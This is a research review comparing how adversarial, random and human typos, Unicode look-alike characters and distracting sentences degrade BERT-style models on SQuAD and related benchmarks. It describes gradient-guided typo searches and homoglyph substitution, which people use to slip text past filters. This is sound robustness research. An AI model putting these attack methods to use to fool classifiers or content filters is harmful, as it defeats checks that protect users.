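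These estimates are probably too low, because the tries aren't really independent. Typos of the same word often have similar effects, and some questions are much more fragile than others. Suppose that half of the questions have a *p* of 0.2 and the other half have a *p* of 0. The average is still 0.1, but ten tries succeed on only 45% of questions instead of 65%. The average typo would therefore have to be more harmful than the formula implies to reach the success rate that Sun and colleagues found.

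Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured the size of this error for image recognition. They slightly rotated and shifted each picture at random, and tested the model on either one altered version or the worst of ten. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy was 92.6% on the original pictures, 60.9% after one random change and 20.1% for the worst of ten. If the tries had been independent, the last figure would have been about 1.4%. On ImageNet, a larger collection, accuracy was 76.0%, 63.4% and 47.8%, and independence predicts about 12% for the worst of ten. The formula overstates the effect of a search, but the worst of ten tries still lowered accuracy far more than a single try.

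### Evidence from other searches

In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide the closest measurement for typos, comparing searched and random typos at the same number of edits. Their search resembles the one by Sun and colleagues. At each step, it picks words with large gradients, generates a batch of typos and keeps the one that brings the model closest to replying that it can't answer. They tested generative models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

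Mistral-7B solved 43.7% of the problems without typos, 39.2% with four random edits and 27.1% with four edits chosen by search. Gemma-7B solved 39.9%, 40.3% and 29.8%, so random typos didn't lower its score, but searched typos lowered it by about 10 points. The exact figures don't carry over to BERT and SQuAD, but random and searched typos can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

The random typos in this comparison also fell in random words, so part of the difference comes from choosing better words. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) tested this choice separately in *Searching for a Search Method*, although they replaced words with similar ones instead of misspelling them. In one test on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, their attack fooled BERT 33.2% of the time when it tried words in order of gradient and 29.9% when it tried them in random order. Across six tests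 on two sets of reviews, using the gradient added between zero and about 8 percentage points. Most of the success therefore came from trying replacements. But these attacks could try other words if the first one failed. With only one typo allowed, the first choice of word matters much more, as the SST results show.

A wider search also does more damage than a narrow one. On SST, Sun and colleagues lowered BERT's accuracy to 69.0 by trying typos in a single word. Pruthi and colleagues tried all their allowed edits throughout the sentence and lowered it to 45.8 with one typo and 24.6 with two. The two teams trained BERT on somewhat different data, but their accuracies without typos were only 2.6 points apart. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues changed 64% of BERT's correct predictions on SST with one edit, and succeeded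 more often when they tried more positions.

With more typos, there are too many combinations to check them all. Jones and colleagues calculated that "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions if each word can contain one typo that leaves its first and last letters in place. They tried only a tiny fraction of each review's versions, but this was enough to lower BERT's accuracy on SST from 93.8 to 8.7.

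On SQuAD itself, another search did much less damage than Sun and colleagues' search. In *AGent*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) attacked questions from SQuAD 1.1 with TextBugger, an older method that also looks for harmful typos. Altering four tokens in each question lowered the score of RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer and on more text, from 92.2 to 71.9. Sun and colleagues had lowered BERT's F1 by more than twice as many points with a single typo.

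The number of candidate typos and the difference between the models may each explain some of this gap. Tran and colleagues show only four altered forms of a word: "South" becomes "Sou th", "Souh", "Souht" or "S0uth". Their result also depended on how they had trained the model. A RoBERTa model that was trained on SQuAD 2.0, and can therefore decline to answer, fell from 86.1 to 56.8 on the same kind of attack. A typo can also harm such a model by making an answerable question look unanswerable.

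## Random and human typos in the question

Typos that people make by accident do far less damage than typos found by a search for ones that fool the model. In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) tested BERT on misspelled versions of the 1,190 English questions in XQuAD. BERT's F1 fell by less than 3 points when people retyped the questions, and by 11 points when a program added random typos. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, one typo per question, found by search, had caused a 42-point drop.

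### Generated and retyped questions

Ravichander and colleagues trained their models on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer. They changed only the questions, because a user types the question but not the passage.

Their program changes each word with a probability of 25%. In each word it changes, it replaces one random character with a neighbour from the same row of the keyboard. "What has a Lama determined to do?" became "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?" A ten-word question gets 2.5 typos on average, and about 6% of such questions (0.75<sup>10</sup>) have none.

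For the human version, three people retyped the questions. They could see the original text but not their own typing, so they couldn't correct their mistakes. One typed "WHat has a Lama determied to do?" Only 51.6% of the retyped questions differed from the original, and 25.7% differed by two or more characters.

The table shows the scores of BERT and three other models. BiDAF is an older model that uses the characters of each word as well as the whole word. BiDAF-ELMo adds word vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence.

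| Model | F1: clean | F1: generated typos | F1: retyped | EM: clean | EM: generated typos | EM: retyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.96 | 57.78 | 68.33 | 60.08 | 45.21 | 56.89 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.38 | 63.80 | 73.32 | 62.61 | 50.93 | 60.76 |
| BERT | 84.66 | 73.64 | 81.84 | 72.77 | 61.76 | 69.16 |
| RoBERTa | 84.42 | 76.97 | 83.37 | 72.35 | 65.04 | 70.92 |

The generated typos lowered BERT's F1 and EM by 11.0 points each. If most of them had only moved the edge of an answer by a word or two, F1 would have fallen much less than EM. They seem instead to have made BERT choose a different part of the passage. Searched typos had lowered EM much more than F1, as one would expect if the search often stopped as soon as the answer changed slightly. This comparison is rough, because answers that were only partly right before can lose F1 without losing EM.

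BERT and RoBERTa were almost equal on clean questions, where BERT got five more exactly right. RoBERTa got 39 more right than BERT on questions with generated typos and 21 more on retyped questions, though the second difference is small enough that chance may account for part of it. Someone who chose between the two by their clean scores would have picked BERT, which lost more on both sets.

Generated typos lowered BiDAF's F1 by 14.2 points, the largest drop among the models tested, although BiDAF reads characters. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that reading characters doesn't by itself guarantee robustness. BiDAF also differs from BERT in size and design and wasn't pretrained on large amounts of text, so comparing the two can't show whether reading characters helped.

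The four models ranked in the same order on generated typos as on the retyped questions. Ravichander and colleagues therefore suggest that generated typos can help developers choose a model when they have no human typos to test on. The sizes of the losses are a less reliable guide, since BERT lost slightly less than BiDAF-ELMo to generated typos but slightly more to human ones.

### How much the number of typos explains

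Ravichander and colleagues attribute the gap between generated and retyped questions to the number of typos. The program changed about 25% of the words and the typists about 9%. (A table of error rates in the same paper gives 23.9% and 7.4%.)

If the loss grows in proportion to the share of misspelled words, the program's typos would cost BERT the following at the typists' error rate:

$$11.0 \times \frac{9}{25} \approx 4.0 \text{ points of F1}$$

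The actual loss from retyping was 2.8 points. The number of typos would then explain about 7.0 of the 8.2 points that separate the two results, or 86%, and 93% with the rates from the table. For EM, the predicted loss is between 3.4 and 4.0 points and the actual loss was 3.6, so the number of typos is enough to explain the whole gap. For RoBERTa, it explains 75% to 80% of the gap in F1.

Nobody has shown that the loss is proportional to the error rate. BERT may cope with one typo by relying on the other words, and fail only when several words are wrong. A low error rate would then do less harm than the formula predicts, and the number of typos could be the whole explanation. A low error rate could also do more harm than the formula predicts, because a second typo can't do much harm to a question that BERT already gets wrong. Researchers would have to run the same program at several error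 rates, including 9%, to find out.

The program makes exactly one substitution in each word it changes. The typists made about 1.4 character edits per wrong word, based on the character and word error rates and counting a swap of two letters as two edits. Fewer edits per word therefore don't explain why the human typos were milder.

Some of the errors may also have been harmless if Ravichander and colleagues used an uncased version of BERT, which would ignore the extra capital in "WHat", for example. They don't say whether they did.

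The average for retyped questions includes the 48.4% that the typists copied perfectly, on which BERT's answers can't have changed, so the whole loss must come from the other 51.6%. On those questions BERT lost about 5.5 points of F1 (2.82 / 0.516) and 7.0 points of EM. These figures are a better estimate of the effect of a user's typo, although about half of these questions had more than one wrong character. The EM loss is also close to the 6 points that a random typo would cause if the search by Sun and colleagues had tried ten independent typos per word. This doesn't confirm that number of tries, but it does show that an average loss of several points on misspelled questions is compatible with a loss of more than fifty under a search.

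### How people really misspell questions

The typists retyped questions with the correct spelling in front of them, so the test leaves out errors by people who don't know how to spell a word, which makes it too mild. It is too harsh in another way, because real users can see what they type and correct some of their slips.

Ravichander and colleagues also looked at 150 questions from Yahoo! Answers, a website where people asked each other for help. Leaving out deliberate spellings such as "thanx", they counted 124 errors:

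| Error | Example | All errors | Likely typing slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apostrophe | it's → its | 55 | 0 |
| Space | a lot → alot | 18 | 4 |
| Missing character | school → schol | 18 | 10 |
| Other replaced character | warranty → warrenty | 12 | 2 |
| Swapped neighbours | type → tpye | 11 | 9 |
| Added character | answer → asnswer | 9 | 5 |
| Neighbouring key | of → if | 1 | 1 |

Only 31 of the 124 errors looked like slips of the fingers, and just one replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, which is the only kind of typo the program makes. Slips usually dropped a letter or swapped two. The sample is small, but it suggests that keyboard substitution is a poor model of the typos people make. This may matter for the scores, since Sun and colleagues found that keyboard substitution was the most harmful type of typo in film reviews.

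Even the "clean" questions contain typos. Ravichander and colleagues found "framd", "betwen", "agenchy" and "beriods" (for "beroids", a kind of sea creature) in SQuAD. BERT's clean score therefore already includes the effect of a few human errors.

Leaving out the question mark, another common habit of people typing queries, did more harm than the retyping. When Ravichander and colleagues removed only the final question mark, BERT's F1 fell 5.1 points to 79.6. Nearly every question in SQuAD ends with one, so BERT was trained on few questions without it. Speech caused a larger loss than either, with F1 falling to 67.1 on questions that people read aloud and Google's speech recogniser transcribed.

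### Which words matter

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether the position of a typo matters when it isn't chosen by an adversarial search. They misspelled either all the function words in a question, which they defined as conjunctions, pronouns and articles, or all the content words, which they defined as nouns and adjectives. Verbs and prepositions belong to neither group. In a separate test, they removed the words instead. The table gives BERT's drop in F1 from its clean score of 84.66.

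| Words affected | Loss when misspelled | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| All function words | 6.7 | 16.9 |
| All content words | 11.7 | 18.7 |

Typos in content words did more harm, as one would expect. In "What causes precipitation to fall?", the noun is the word that identifies the right sentence. But the paper doesn't report how many words were in each group, so the figures don't show how much harm a single typo of each kind does.

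Typos in function words cause a surprisingly large loss, even though these words seem to carry little meaning. One possible reason is that question words such as "who" and "what" are pronouns. If Ravichander and colleagues counted them as function words, a typo in "who" could hide that the answer should be a person.

Removing words hurt BERT's performance more than misspelling them, by 10.2 points for function words and 7.0 for content words, so BERT evidently still gets some information from misspelled words. Part of the difference may come from grammar, because a misspelled word keeps its place in the sentence, while removing a question's nouns breaks its structure.

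BERT can also often find the answer from the remaining words. With a typo in every noun and adjective, its F1 was still about 73, and with all of those words removed, it was 66. A SQuAD passage is only a paragraph, so the rest of the question can be enough to find the answer. The F1 of 45.9 that Sun and colleagues reached with one typo per question must therefore be due in large part to the search. A typo in the most important word would do much less harm if it had not been selected for its effect.

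For the last of these tests, Ravichander and colleagues started with 4,518 entries from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings and tried to keep only typing slips. They dropped errors that sound like the correct word, such as "artical" for "article", and kept errors such as "adn" for "and". This left 1,742 misspellings of 1,489 words. In a check of 100 entries, the filter's decisions matched human judgement on 83.

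They then inserted these misspellings into 2,716 questions that contained at least one of the words. BERT scored an F1 of 78.6 on these questions, a reported loss of 6.1 points. This is close to the estimated loss of 5.5 points for retyped questions with at least one error.

The 6.1-point loss is uncertain, however, because it was calculated from BERT's clean score on XQuAD, which has only 1,190 questions. The 2,716 misspelled questions must either include several versions of the same question or come from a larger set. If they came from the full SQuAD development set, where the same model scored 88.75 without typos, the loss would be closer to 10 points. The paper doesn't report the clean score on these 2,716 questions, which is needed to calculate the actual loss.

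### Changing letters or changing words

An unpublished 2019 manuscript by Yang and Gao, *Can Machines Read Jmulbed Senetcnes?*, compared the effects of misspellings with those of adding and removing whole words. According to Sperduti and Moreo's survey, Yang and Gao tested an ordinary BERT model on customer reviews, question answering and sentence similarity, and misspellings did significantly more harm than changes to whole words. The survey gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether the difference was as large in question answering as in the other tasks.

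*Evaluating Neural Model Robustness* (2021) reports a similar result for systems that answer questions about a text. Changing characters did more damage than changing words or paraphrasing. The changes were adversarial, so the result may partly depend on how many options the attack had at each level.

Differences in method may explain why both results disagree with the removal test by Ravichander and colleagues, in which removing a word did more harm than misspelling it. Ravichander and colleagues misspelled and removed the same words, whereas a study that misspells many words and removes only a few can easily find that misspellings do more harm. The tests also removed different words, and a question can often lose a word such as "the" without becoming unclear. A ranking of typos against other kinds of noise therefore means little unless the amounts of noise are comparable.

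### When the system declines to answer

All the models in *NoiseQA* had to pick a span from the passage. A system trained on SQuAD 2.0 can also respond that the passage has no answer, so a typo can make it either pick the wrong span or wrongly respond that there is no answer.

Suppose "gravity" scores 10.5, "no answer" scores 9.0 and the threshold for abstaining is zero, so BERT correctly answers "gravity". If a typo in the question lowers the score of every span by 2 points but leaves the "no answer" score unchanged, "gravity" is still the best span, but BERT abstains because 8.5 is below 9.0. A system trained on SQuAD 1.1 would still answer "gravity" because it always chooses a span. A typo can therefore make a system that can abstain fail just by lowering its confidence, even when it still ranks the right span first.

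Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, measured how often this happens under a different kind of attack. They left the question unchanged and added a distracting sentence to the passage, much as Jia and Liang had done. They trained three models on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0. The third model, SpanBERT, is a version of BERT pretrained to predict whole spans. They tested all the models on answerable questions, and also tested those trained on SQuAD 2.0 on unanswerable ones. The table shows F1 on the answerable questions before and after the attack.

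| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, not allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 58.9 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

The models trained on SQuAD 2.0 had the lowest scores under attack when they could abstain and the highest when they couldn't. Many of their errors were abstentions. Counting an answer as correct if its F1 was above 50%, Tran and colleagues found that the attack made BERT switch from a correct answer to "no answer" on 14.7% of the questions, and to a wrong answer on 10.9%. For RoBERTa, the figures were 20.5% and 8.0%.

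When BERT switched to "no answer", its second choice was often right, with an average F1 of 42.5. Tran and colleagues conclude that training on unanswerable questions had made the models more robust, but that abstention hid the improvement. Developers can recover it by preventing the model from abstaining, but only if they know that every question has an answer, which is rarely the case with questions from real users.

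Typos may well have a similar effect, since they also disturb the match between question and passage. Consistent with this, the TextBugger attack did more harm to the RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD 2.0 than to the one trained on SQuAD 1.1. But the attack searched for harmful typos, and the totals don't separate abstentions from wrong answers. If random typos also cause abstentions, the losses in *NoiseQA* underestimate those of systems that can decline to answer.

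For a user, "no answer" is usually a less harmful error than a wrong answer, but both score zero on EM and F1. On the full SQuAD 2.0 set, abstentions can also hide the damage from typos. If typos make a system abstain on 500 answerable questions that it used to get right, and on 500 unanswerable questions that it used to answer wrongly, its EM stays the same even though it now fails on 500 more answerable questions.

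## Noise in the passage

Passages can contain typos too, for example when the text comes from a forum post or a poor scan. Because passages are much longer than questions, the same error rate produces many more typos. Every SQuAD passage has at least 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. If one word in four has a typo, as in the generated questions of *NoiseQA*, an 80-word passage contains about 20 typos, while a ten-word question contains two or three.

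Some of these typos will fall in the answer itself. If each word has a 25% chance of a typo, a three-word answer has a 58% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.75<sup>3</sup>). If the answer is "gravity" and the passage on precipitation reads "falls under gravtiy", BERT scores zero even when it selects the right span.

A typo in the passage can change the answer itself, so that "gravity" becomes "gravtiy" and no longer matches the reference answer. Researchers avoid this in one of three ways, and each affects what they measure. They can change the reference answer to "gravtiy" too, which rewards a system for copying the misspelled word. They can keep typos out of the answer, but then it may stand out as the only clean text in the passage. Or they can drop every question whose answer no longer appears in the passage, which removes the cases where a typo changed the answer.

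### A typo in every word

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) altered every word of the passages in the SQuAD 1.1 development set. They used five kinds of noise modelled on those of Belinkov and Bisk, left the questions unchanged, and changed the reference answers to match the altered passages. The table shows EM for the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and the related model XLNet, and for Match-LSTM, an older recurrent system.

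| Noise | "expression" becomes | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | Match-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean score) | expression | 82.5 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 60.8 |
| Collected misspellings | – | 47.7 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 19.7 |
| Swap | exrpession | 33.8 | 46.1 | 43.0 | 17.8 |
| Inner letters shuffled | esroxiespn | 28.6 | 32.2 | 31.9 | 20.2 |
| Keyboard substitution | exprwssion | 23.1 | 30.4 | 27.2 | 9.4 |
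| All letters shuffled | rsnixpoees | 5.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

Keyboard substitution in every word of the passage lowered BERT's EM by 59.4 points, or 72%, to 23.1. Sun and colleagues got almost the same score, 23.6, with a single typo in the question, chosen by search. The comparison is rough because they used the smaller base model.

A distracting sentence in the passage hurt the same models less than misspellings did. BERT's EM fell to 64.6 with one such sentence and to 55.9 with the worst of several, a loss of 26.6 points, while even the collected misspellings lowered it by 34.8. But a distracting sentence leaves the rest of the passage intact, so the two kinds of noise damage very different amounts of text.

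Aspillaga and colleagues found that keyboard substitutions did more harm than swaps. They had expected the reverse, because a swap moves two characters and a substitution changes only one. They suggest that the pieces of a word with a swap may be closer to the original in the model's vector space, or that swaps may have been more common in the pretraining data. Both explanations have some support. Li and colleagues found that swaps moved BERT's word vectors slightly less than keyboard substitutions did, and swaps were far more common in the Yahoo! questions that Ravichander and colleagues examined. However, Match-LSTM showed the same pattern without BERT's kind of pretraining, so part of the cause may be the noise itself. A swap can't change a one-letter word such as "a", and swapping a double letter has no effect.

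Shuffling all the inner letters of a word lowered BERT's score by only 5.2 points more than swapping two letters did, and it lowered Match-LSTM's score less than swapping did. One likely reason is that shuffling leaves words of up to three letters unchanged. For example, an altered passage about Genghis Khan still contains "was", "of", "the" and "Jin". Swapping, at least as the paper defines it, could change such words.

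When all the letters within each word were shuffled, every model scored close to zero. Few people could read a passage full of words like "rsnixpoees" either, so this result shows little about how well BERT handles typos.

The passage about Genghis Khan also shows the effect of changing the reference answers. The question asks who received command of the Mongol forces against the Jin dynasty. The general's name was Muqali, but the altered passage calls him "Maluqi", so "Maluqi" becomes the correct answer. A system that recognised the name and answered "Muqali" would score zero. This doesn't matter for BERT, which can only copy its answer from the passage, but a generative model would lose points for correcting the name.

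The collected misspellings lowered scores the least. Aspillaga and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen such errors in pretraining. But the researchers could only replace words for which they had a recorded misspelling, and they don't report what share of words that was. If it was as low as the roughly 40% in Belinkov and Bisk's German text, the passages contained far fewer errors than in the other tests. Real passages would contain even fewer, so Aspillaga and colleagues regard BERT's score of 47.7 as a kind of lower bound on its score with real misspellings.

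### Characters that only look the same

A passage can also look normal to a reader and still cause BERT to make errors. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021), in *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, replaced 25% of the characters in each passage with look-alikes from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. For example, Cyrillic has a letter that looks like the Latin "a" but has a different number. Two people who checked a sample of 100 altered passages from SQuAD couldn't tell them from the originals.

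Look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic letter in an English word, differ from typos because people insert them on purpose, usually to get spam or fake web addresses past a filter. They are also easier to undo, because a program can use a fixed table to turn each one back into the ordinary letter, while a typo such as "fro" could stand for "for" or "from".

Typos and look-alike characters affect BERT's tokenizer in much the same way, because both cause it to split a word into different pieces. A look-alike can do more damage than a typo, since a character missing from the vocabulary turns the whole word into the "unknown" token.

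Winston Wu and colleagues tested a large BERT model and BiDAF-ELMo, the older system that reads characters, on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The creators of TriviaQA wrote its trivia questions first and then looked for texts that contained the answers. The table shows the number of wrong answers.

| Training passages | Test passages | BERT, SQuAD | BiDAF-ELMo, SQuAD | BERT, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
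| Clean | Clean | 1,732 | 3,732 | 6,089 |
| Clean | Altered | 4,028 | 7,879 | 7,608 |
| Half altered | Altered | 1,931 | 3,115 | 5,908 |
| All altered | Altered | 1,856 | 3,794 | 5,880 |
| A clean and an altered copy of each | Altered | 2,176 | 2,911 | 5,963 |
| Three models combined | Altered | 2,509 | 3,698 | 3,935 |

Across all 10,570 questions in the SQuAD development set, BERT's share of correct answers fell from 83.6% to 61.9%, and BiDAF-ELMo's fell from 64.7% to 25.5%. Reading text character by character did not protect BiDAF-ELMo from characters it had rarely or never seen in training.

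Training on altered passages removed most of the damage. With half of the training examples altered, BERT made 1,931 errors on SQuAD, only 199 more than on clean text. When Winston Wu and colleagues instead replaced 25% of the words with related ones, the same approach reduced errors only from 2,981 to 2,858. This may be because replacing words often destroys information. The people who checked the passages found that the meaning had survived in only 65% of those with replaced words.

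Part of the recovery from look-alikes may not be real, because the answer in each passage kept its ordinary letters. If the program replaced each character with a probability of 25%, a ten-character stretch elsewhere in the passage had only about a 6% chance of staying unchanged (0.75<sup>10</sup>). A model trained on such passages could learn to pick out unchanged text instead of using the question.

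Some of the results are what one would expect from such a shortcut, since noise shouldn't otherwise make questions easier to answer. After training on half-altered data, BiDAF-ELMo made 3,115 errors on altered passages, fewer than the 3,732 that the ordinary version made on clean ones. On TriviaQA, BERT also did slightly better on altered passages after all three kinds of training than it originally did on clean text. On SQuAD, however, BERT still made more errors than it originally did on clean passages, and nobody has tested whether the models use the shortcut. Altering the answers as well, and changing the references to match, would show whether they do.

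The last row of the table combines the models trained on clean, half-altered and fully altered data. The combined answer keeps every word that at least two of the three models gave. In one example from the passages with replaced words, the models answered "Orientalism", "behaviourism identities" and "The discourse of Orientalism", which combine to the correct answer, "Orientalism". This method greatly reduced the errors on TriviaQA, but on SQuAD it did worse than the best single model. One of the three models had only seen clean text and was often wrong, so including its answers could make the combined answer worse as well as better.

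### Typos in the words that matter

A typo in every word makes a passage hard for people too. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, avoided this by misspelling only the words most likely to matter. Their benchmark, AdvRACE, is based on RACE, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. One of its tests, CharSwap, swaps two neighbouring inner letters in words of at least four letters. It alters the question's keywords and any passage keyword that also appears in the question or the answer options. This affects 7.1% of all words.

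The options contain no added typos. In one example, the passage has "skateborad park" but the correct option has "skateboard park", so the two no longer match exactly.

| | Clean accuracy | CharSwap | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 68.5 | 48.8 | 19.7 |
| XLNet | 79.9 | 63.4 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa large | 83.7 | 69.4 | 14.3 |
| ALBERT | 86.0 | 73.0 | 13.0 |
| People (50 questions) | 100.0 | 94.0 | 6.0 |

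Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. BERT's lead over guessing fell by 45%, from 43.5 to 23.8 points. The people made three mistakes on the 50 misspelled questions, which Si and colleagues attribute to misunderstandings of the original text, not to the typos.

CharSwap puts its typos in deliberately chosen words, but it doesn't use a model to choose the typos, so they aren't adversarial in the sense used here. They break the matches between passage, question and options that BERT probably relies on. If those matches are important, a large loss from so few typos is to be expected. To confirm this, researchers would have to misspell the same number of other words and compare the losses. The test also can't show how much of the damage came from typos in the passage, because it altered the questions too.

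Distracting sentences did more damage than typos here, lowering BERT's accuracy to 25.5, about the level of guessing. The same was true of all four models, but Aspillaga and colleagues found the reverse on SQuAD, where the noise affected every word. Which looks worse therefore depends largely on how many typos there are. Training on passages with CharSwap typos raised RoBERTa's score on the test from 69.4 to 74.1, but lowered its score on clean passages from 83.7 to 81.5.

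People can also search for damaging typos by hand. In *Human Adversarial QA*, Rahurkar, Olson and Tadepalli asked 15 people with a background in deep learning to edit SQuAD passages so that BERT gave a wrong answer while the right one remained in the text. They had four minutes for each of ten passages and could check BERT's answer after every edit. On average, 36.2% of their attempts succeeded.

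A single typo in the passage, "Mitochondira", changed BERT's answer to a question about how chloroplasts are similar to mitochondria. But misspellings accounted for only 6 of the 118 successful edits that Rahurkar and colleagues counted, compared with 24 for splitting the sentence that contained the answer and 19 for adding a distracting sentence. They don't report how often people tried each method, so people may simply have tried misspelling less often.

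### Sparser noise and more abstentions

Random typos do much less harm when they affect only some words. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, added several kinds of random noise to SQuAD passages. The table shows the relative change in F1 for two copies of uncased BERT-base that they trained, one on SQuAD 1.1 and the other, which could abstain, on SQuAD 2.0.

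| Noise | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0, answerable | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors typical of scanned text | −4.65% | −11.45% | +3.91% |
| Characters added | −7.85% | −17.34% | +5.11% |
| Characters replaced | −7.32% | −17.29% | +5.64% |
| Inner letters swapped | −7.30% | −17.17% | +6.54% |

The losses on SQuAD 1.1 are a small fraction of those Aspillaga and colleagues reported. Yulong Wu and colleagues don't give the share of characters or words they altered, but it must have been much lower than in Aspillaga's study. The cased large version of BERT lost only 2% to 4% on the same tests.

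The results on SQuAD 2.0 show that random typos make BERT abstain more often, since its higher scores on unanswerable questions can only come from extra abstentions. On answerable questions, the model that could abstain had more than twice the relative loss of the one that couldn't. Added characters lowered F1 by only 6.02% across SQuAD 2.0, which hides a loss of more than 17% on answerable questions.

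### Real edits to Wikipedia

Yulong Wu and colleagues used people's edits to the Wikipedia articles behind SQuAD's passages as a source of natural variation. They compared each version of an article with the next, looked for edited paragraphs that matched a SQuAD passage, and replaced the passage with the edited version. The questions and reference answers stayed the same. They kept a passage only if all the reference answers to at least one of its questions still appeared in the new text.

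The edits made little difference to the 16 encoder models, which include BERT and its relatives. The largest relative loss in F1 was 1.00% on SQuAD 1.1, 1.52% on SQuAD 2.0, and 3.06% on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0 alone. The four versions of BERT lost between 0.21% and 0.87% on SQuAD 1.1. An earlier version of the paper, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), calls these losses "negligible".

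Editors mainly rephrased sentences or added information, so the small losses don't show that BERT is robust to typos. Some changed the spelling, but usually to correct it, so the new passage may contain fewer typos than the old one. The rule for keeping passages also tends to exclude cases where an edit misspelled the answer.

In the example shown in the paper that is closest to a typo, a vandal changed "World War II" to "World War V" in a passage saying that Jacksonville suffered from urban sprawl after the war. The question asks what the city suffered from after World War I, which the passage doesn't say. Two models correctly abstained before the edit, but both answered "rapid urban sprawl" after it.

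The position of an edit mattered more than its size or type. Yulong Wu and colleagues compared answerable questions where an edit misled at least one model with those that every model still answered correctly. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the first group and 71.5% of the second. The number of bytes changed had almost no correlation with failure. If typos behave similarly, one in the answer sentence should do more harm than several elsewhere, but the study didn't test this.

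The paper also reports much larger losses of up to 28.28% on two "challenge sets" with 234 and 442 questions. These sets contain only questions where at least one encoder model was exactly right with one version of the passage and mostly or entirely wrong with the other. Yulong Wu and colleagues also chose which version to call the original, picking the order that produced more failures, so the "edited" passage can be the older one.

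This selection guarantees a loss for the encoder models as a group. Suppose that edits to 1,000 passages turn 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones, leaving the total score unchanged. If a researcher keeps only the 50 questions that went wrong, the score on them falls from 100 to 0. The actual selection was less extreme because it kept a question if at least one of 16 models failed on it. On the challenge sets, the cased large version of BERT lost 16% and 19% of its F1, compared with about half a percent on the full sets.

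The selection didn't use the generative models, so their losses are more informative. GPT-4o lost 7.79% on the first set and 6.22% on the second, which suggests that some passages are harder for many kinds of model. But these losses don't show what a typical edit does, because the questions are the ones where edits did the most harm to other models. People could still answer 86% of the 210 examples that had misled an encoder model.

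The 28.28% figure is also a relative loss from a very low score. It comes from Falcon-7B, an older open model that fell from 32.81 to 23.53 on the second set. Qwen2.5-7B also lost 9.28 points, but since it started at 76.02, its relative loss was only 12.21%. On four other datasets, where Yulong Wu and colleagues didn't choose questions based on encoder failures, most generative models lost less than 5%, and a few scored higher after the edits.

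## Why the same typo hurts question answering and sentiment classification differently

Sun and colleagues compared BERT's losses on the two tasks and concluded that it was "much more brittle" in question answering than in sentiment classification. Moradi and Samwald (2021) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*. They tested BERT on five tasks, including these two, and wrote that noise hurt question answering less than the other tasks.

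### A test in which question answering did well

Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned the large, cased version of BERT on clean text and then tested it on altered text. They picked the words to alter at random, without searching for harmful changes. Seven of their alterations work on characters and either insert, delete or repeat a character, replace it with a keyboard neighbour, swap it with the next one, change capitals, or use a misspelling from Wikipedia's list. They applied each alteration separately to all the test examples, with a limit of one to four changes per example. Another seven affect whole words, for example by repeating one.

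The table shows how many points BERT loses on average across the seven character-level alterations. The tasks use different measures (accuracy, F1 or correlation), so the losses are only roughly comparable.

| Task | Dataset | Clean score | Loss, one change | Loss, up to four changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | SST | 92.2 | 17.4 | 21.3 | 3.9 |
| Sorting questions by type | TREC | 90.4 | 15.8 | 18.3 | 2.5 |
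| Finding names | CoNLL-2003 | 92.6 | 12.2 | 16.9 | 4.7 |
| Question answering | WikiQA | 91.6 | 12.2 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| Rating the similarity of two sentences | STS-B | 82.5 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 3.8 |

BERT lost less in question answering than in sentiment classification. But it lost just as much in finding names, and less in rating similarity, so the general conclusion doesn't fit these figures. It fits the results for word-level alterations better. With one such change, BERT lost 8.8 points in question answering, which tied with sorting questions for the smallest loss.

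Moradi and Samwald's question answering task, WikiQA, is also very different from SQuAD. It has about 3,000 questions and 29,000 sentences. For each question, a system picks the answer from roughly ten sentences instead of thousands of spans, and it can't lose points by starting or ending an answer in the wrong place. In the examples they print, such as "What deos alkali do to liqiuds?", the typos are in the question and the candidate sentences are intact. They don't say whether this was true of the whole test.

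Their losses are also surprisingly large. BERT lost 17.4 points on SST after one random change, but only 6.8 when Sun and colleagues put one typo in a random word, even though they searched for a harmful typo. Changing the capitals of a single word lowered the score by 15.5 points. Yet raising the limit from one change to four lowered it by only another 3.9. If each typo has a small chance of changing the result, the second should do almost as much harm as the first.

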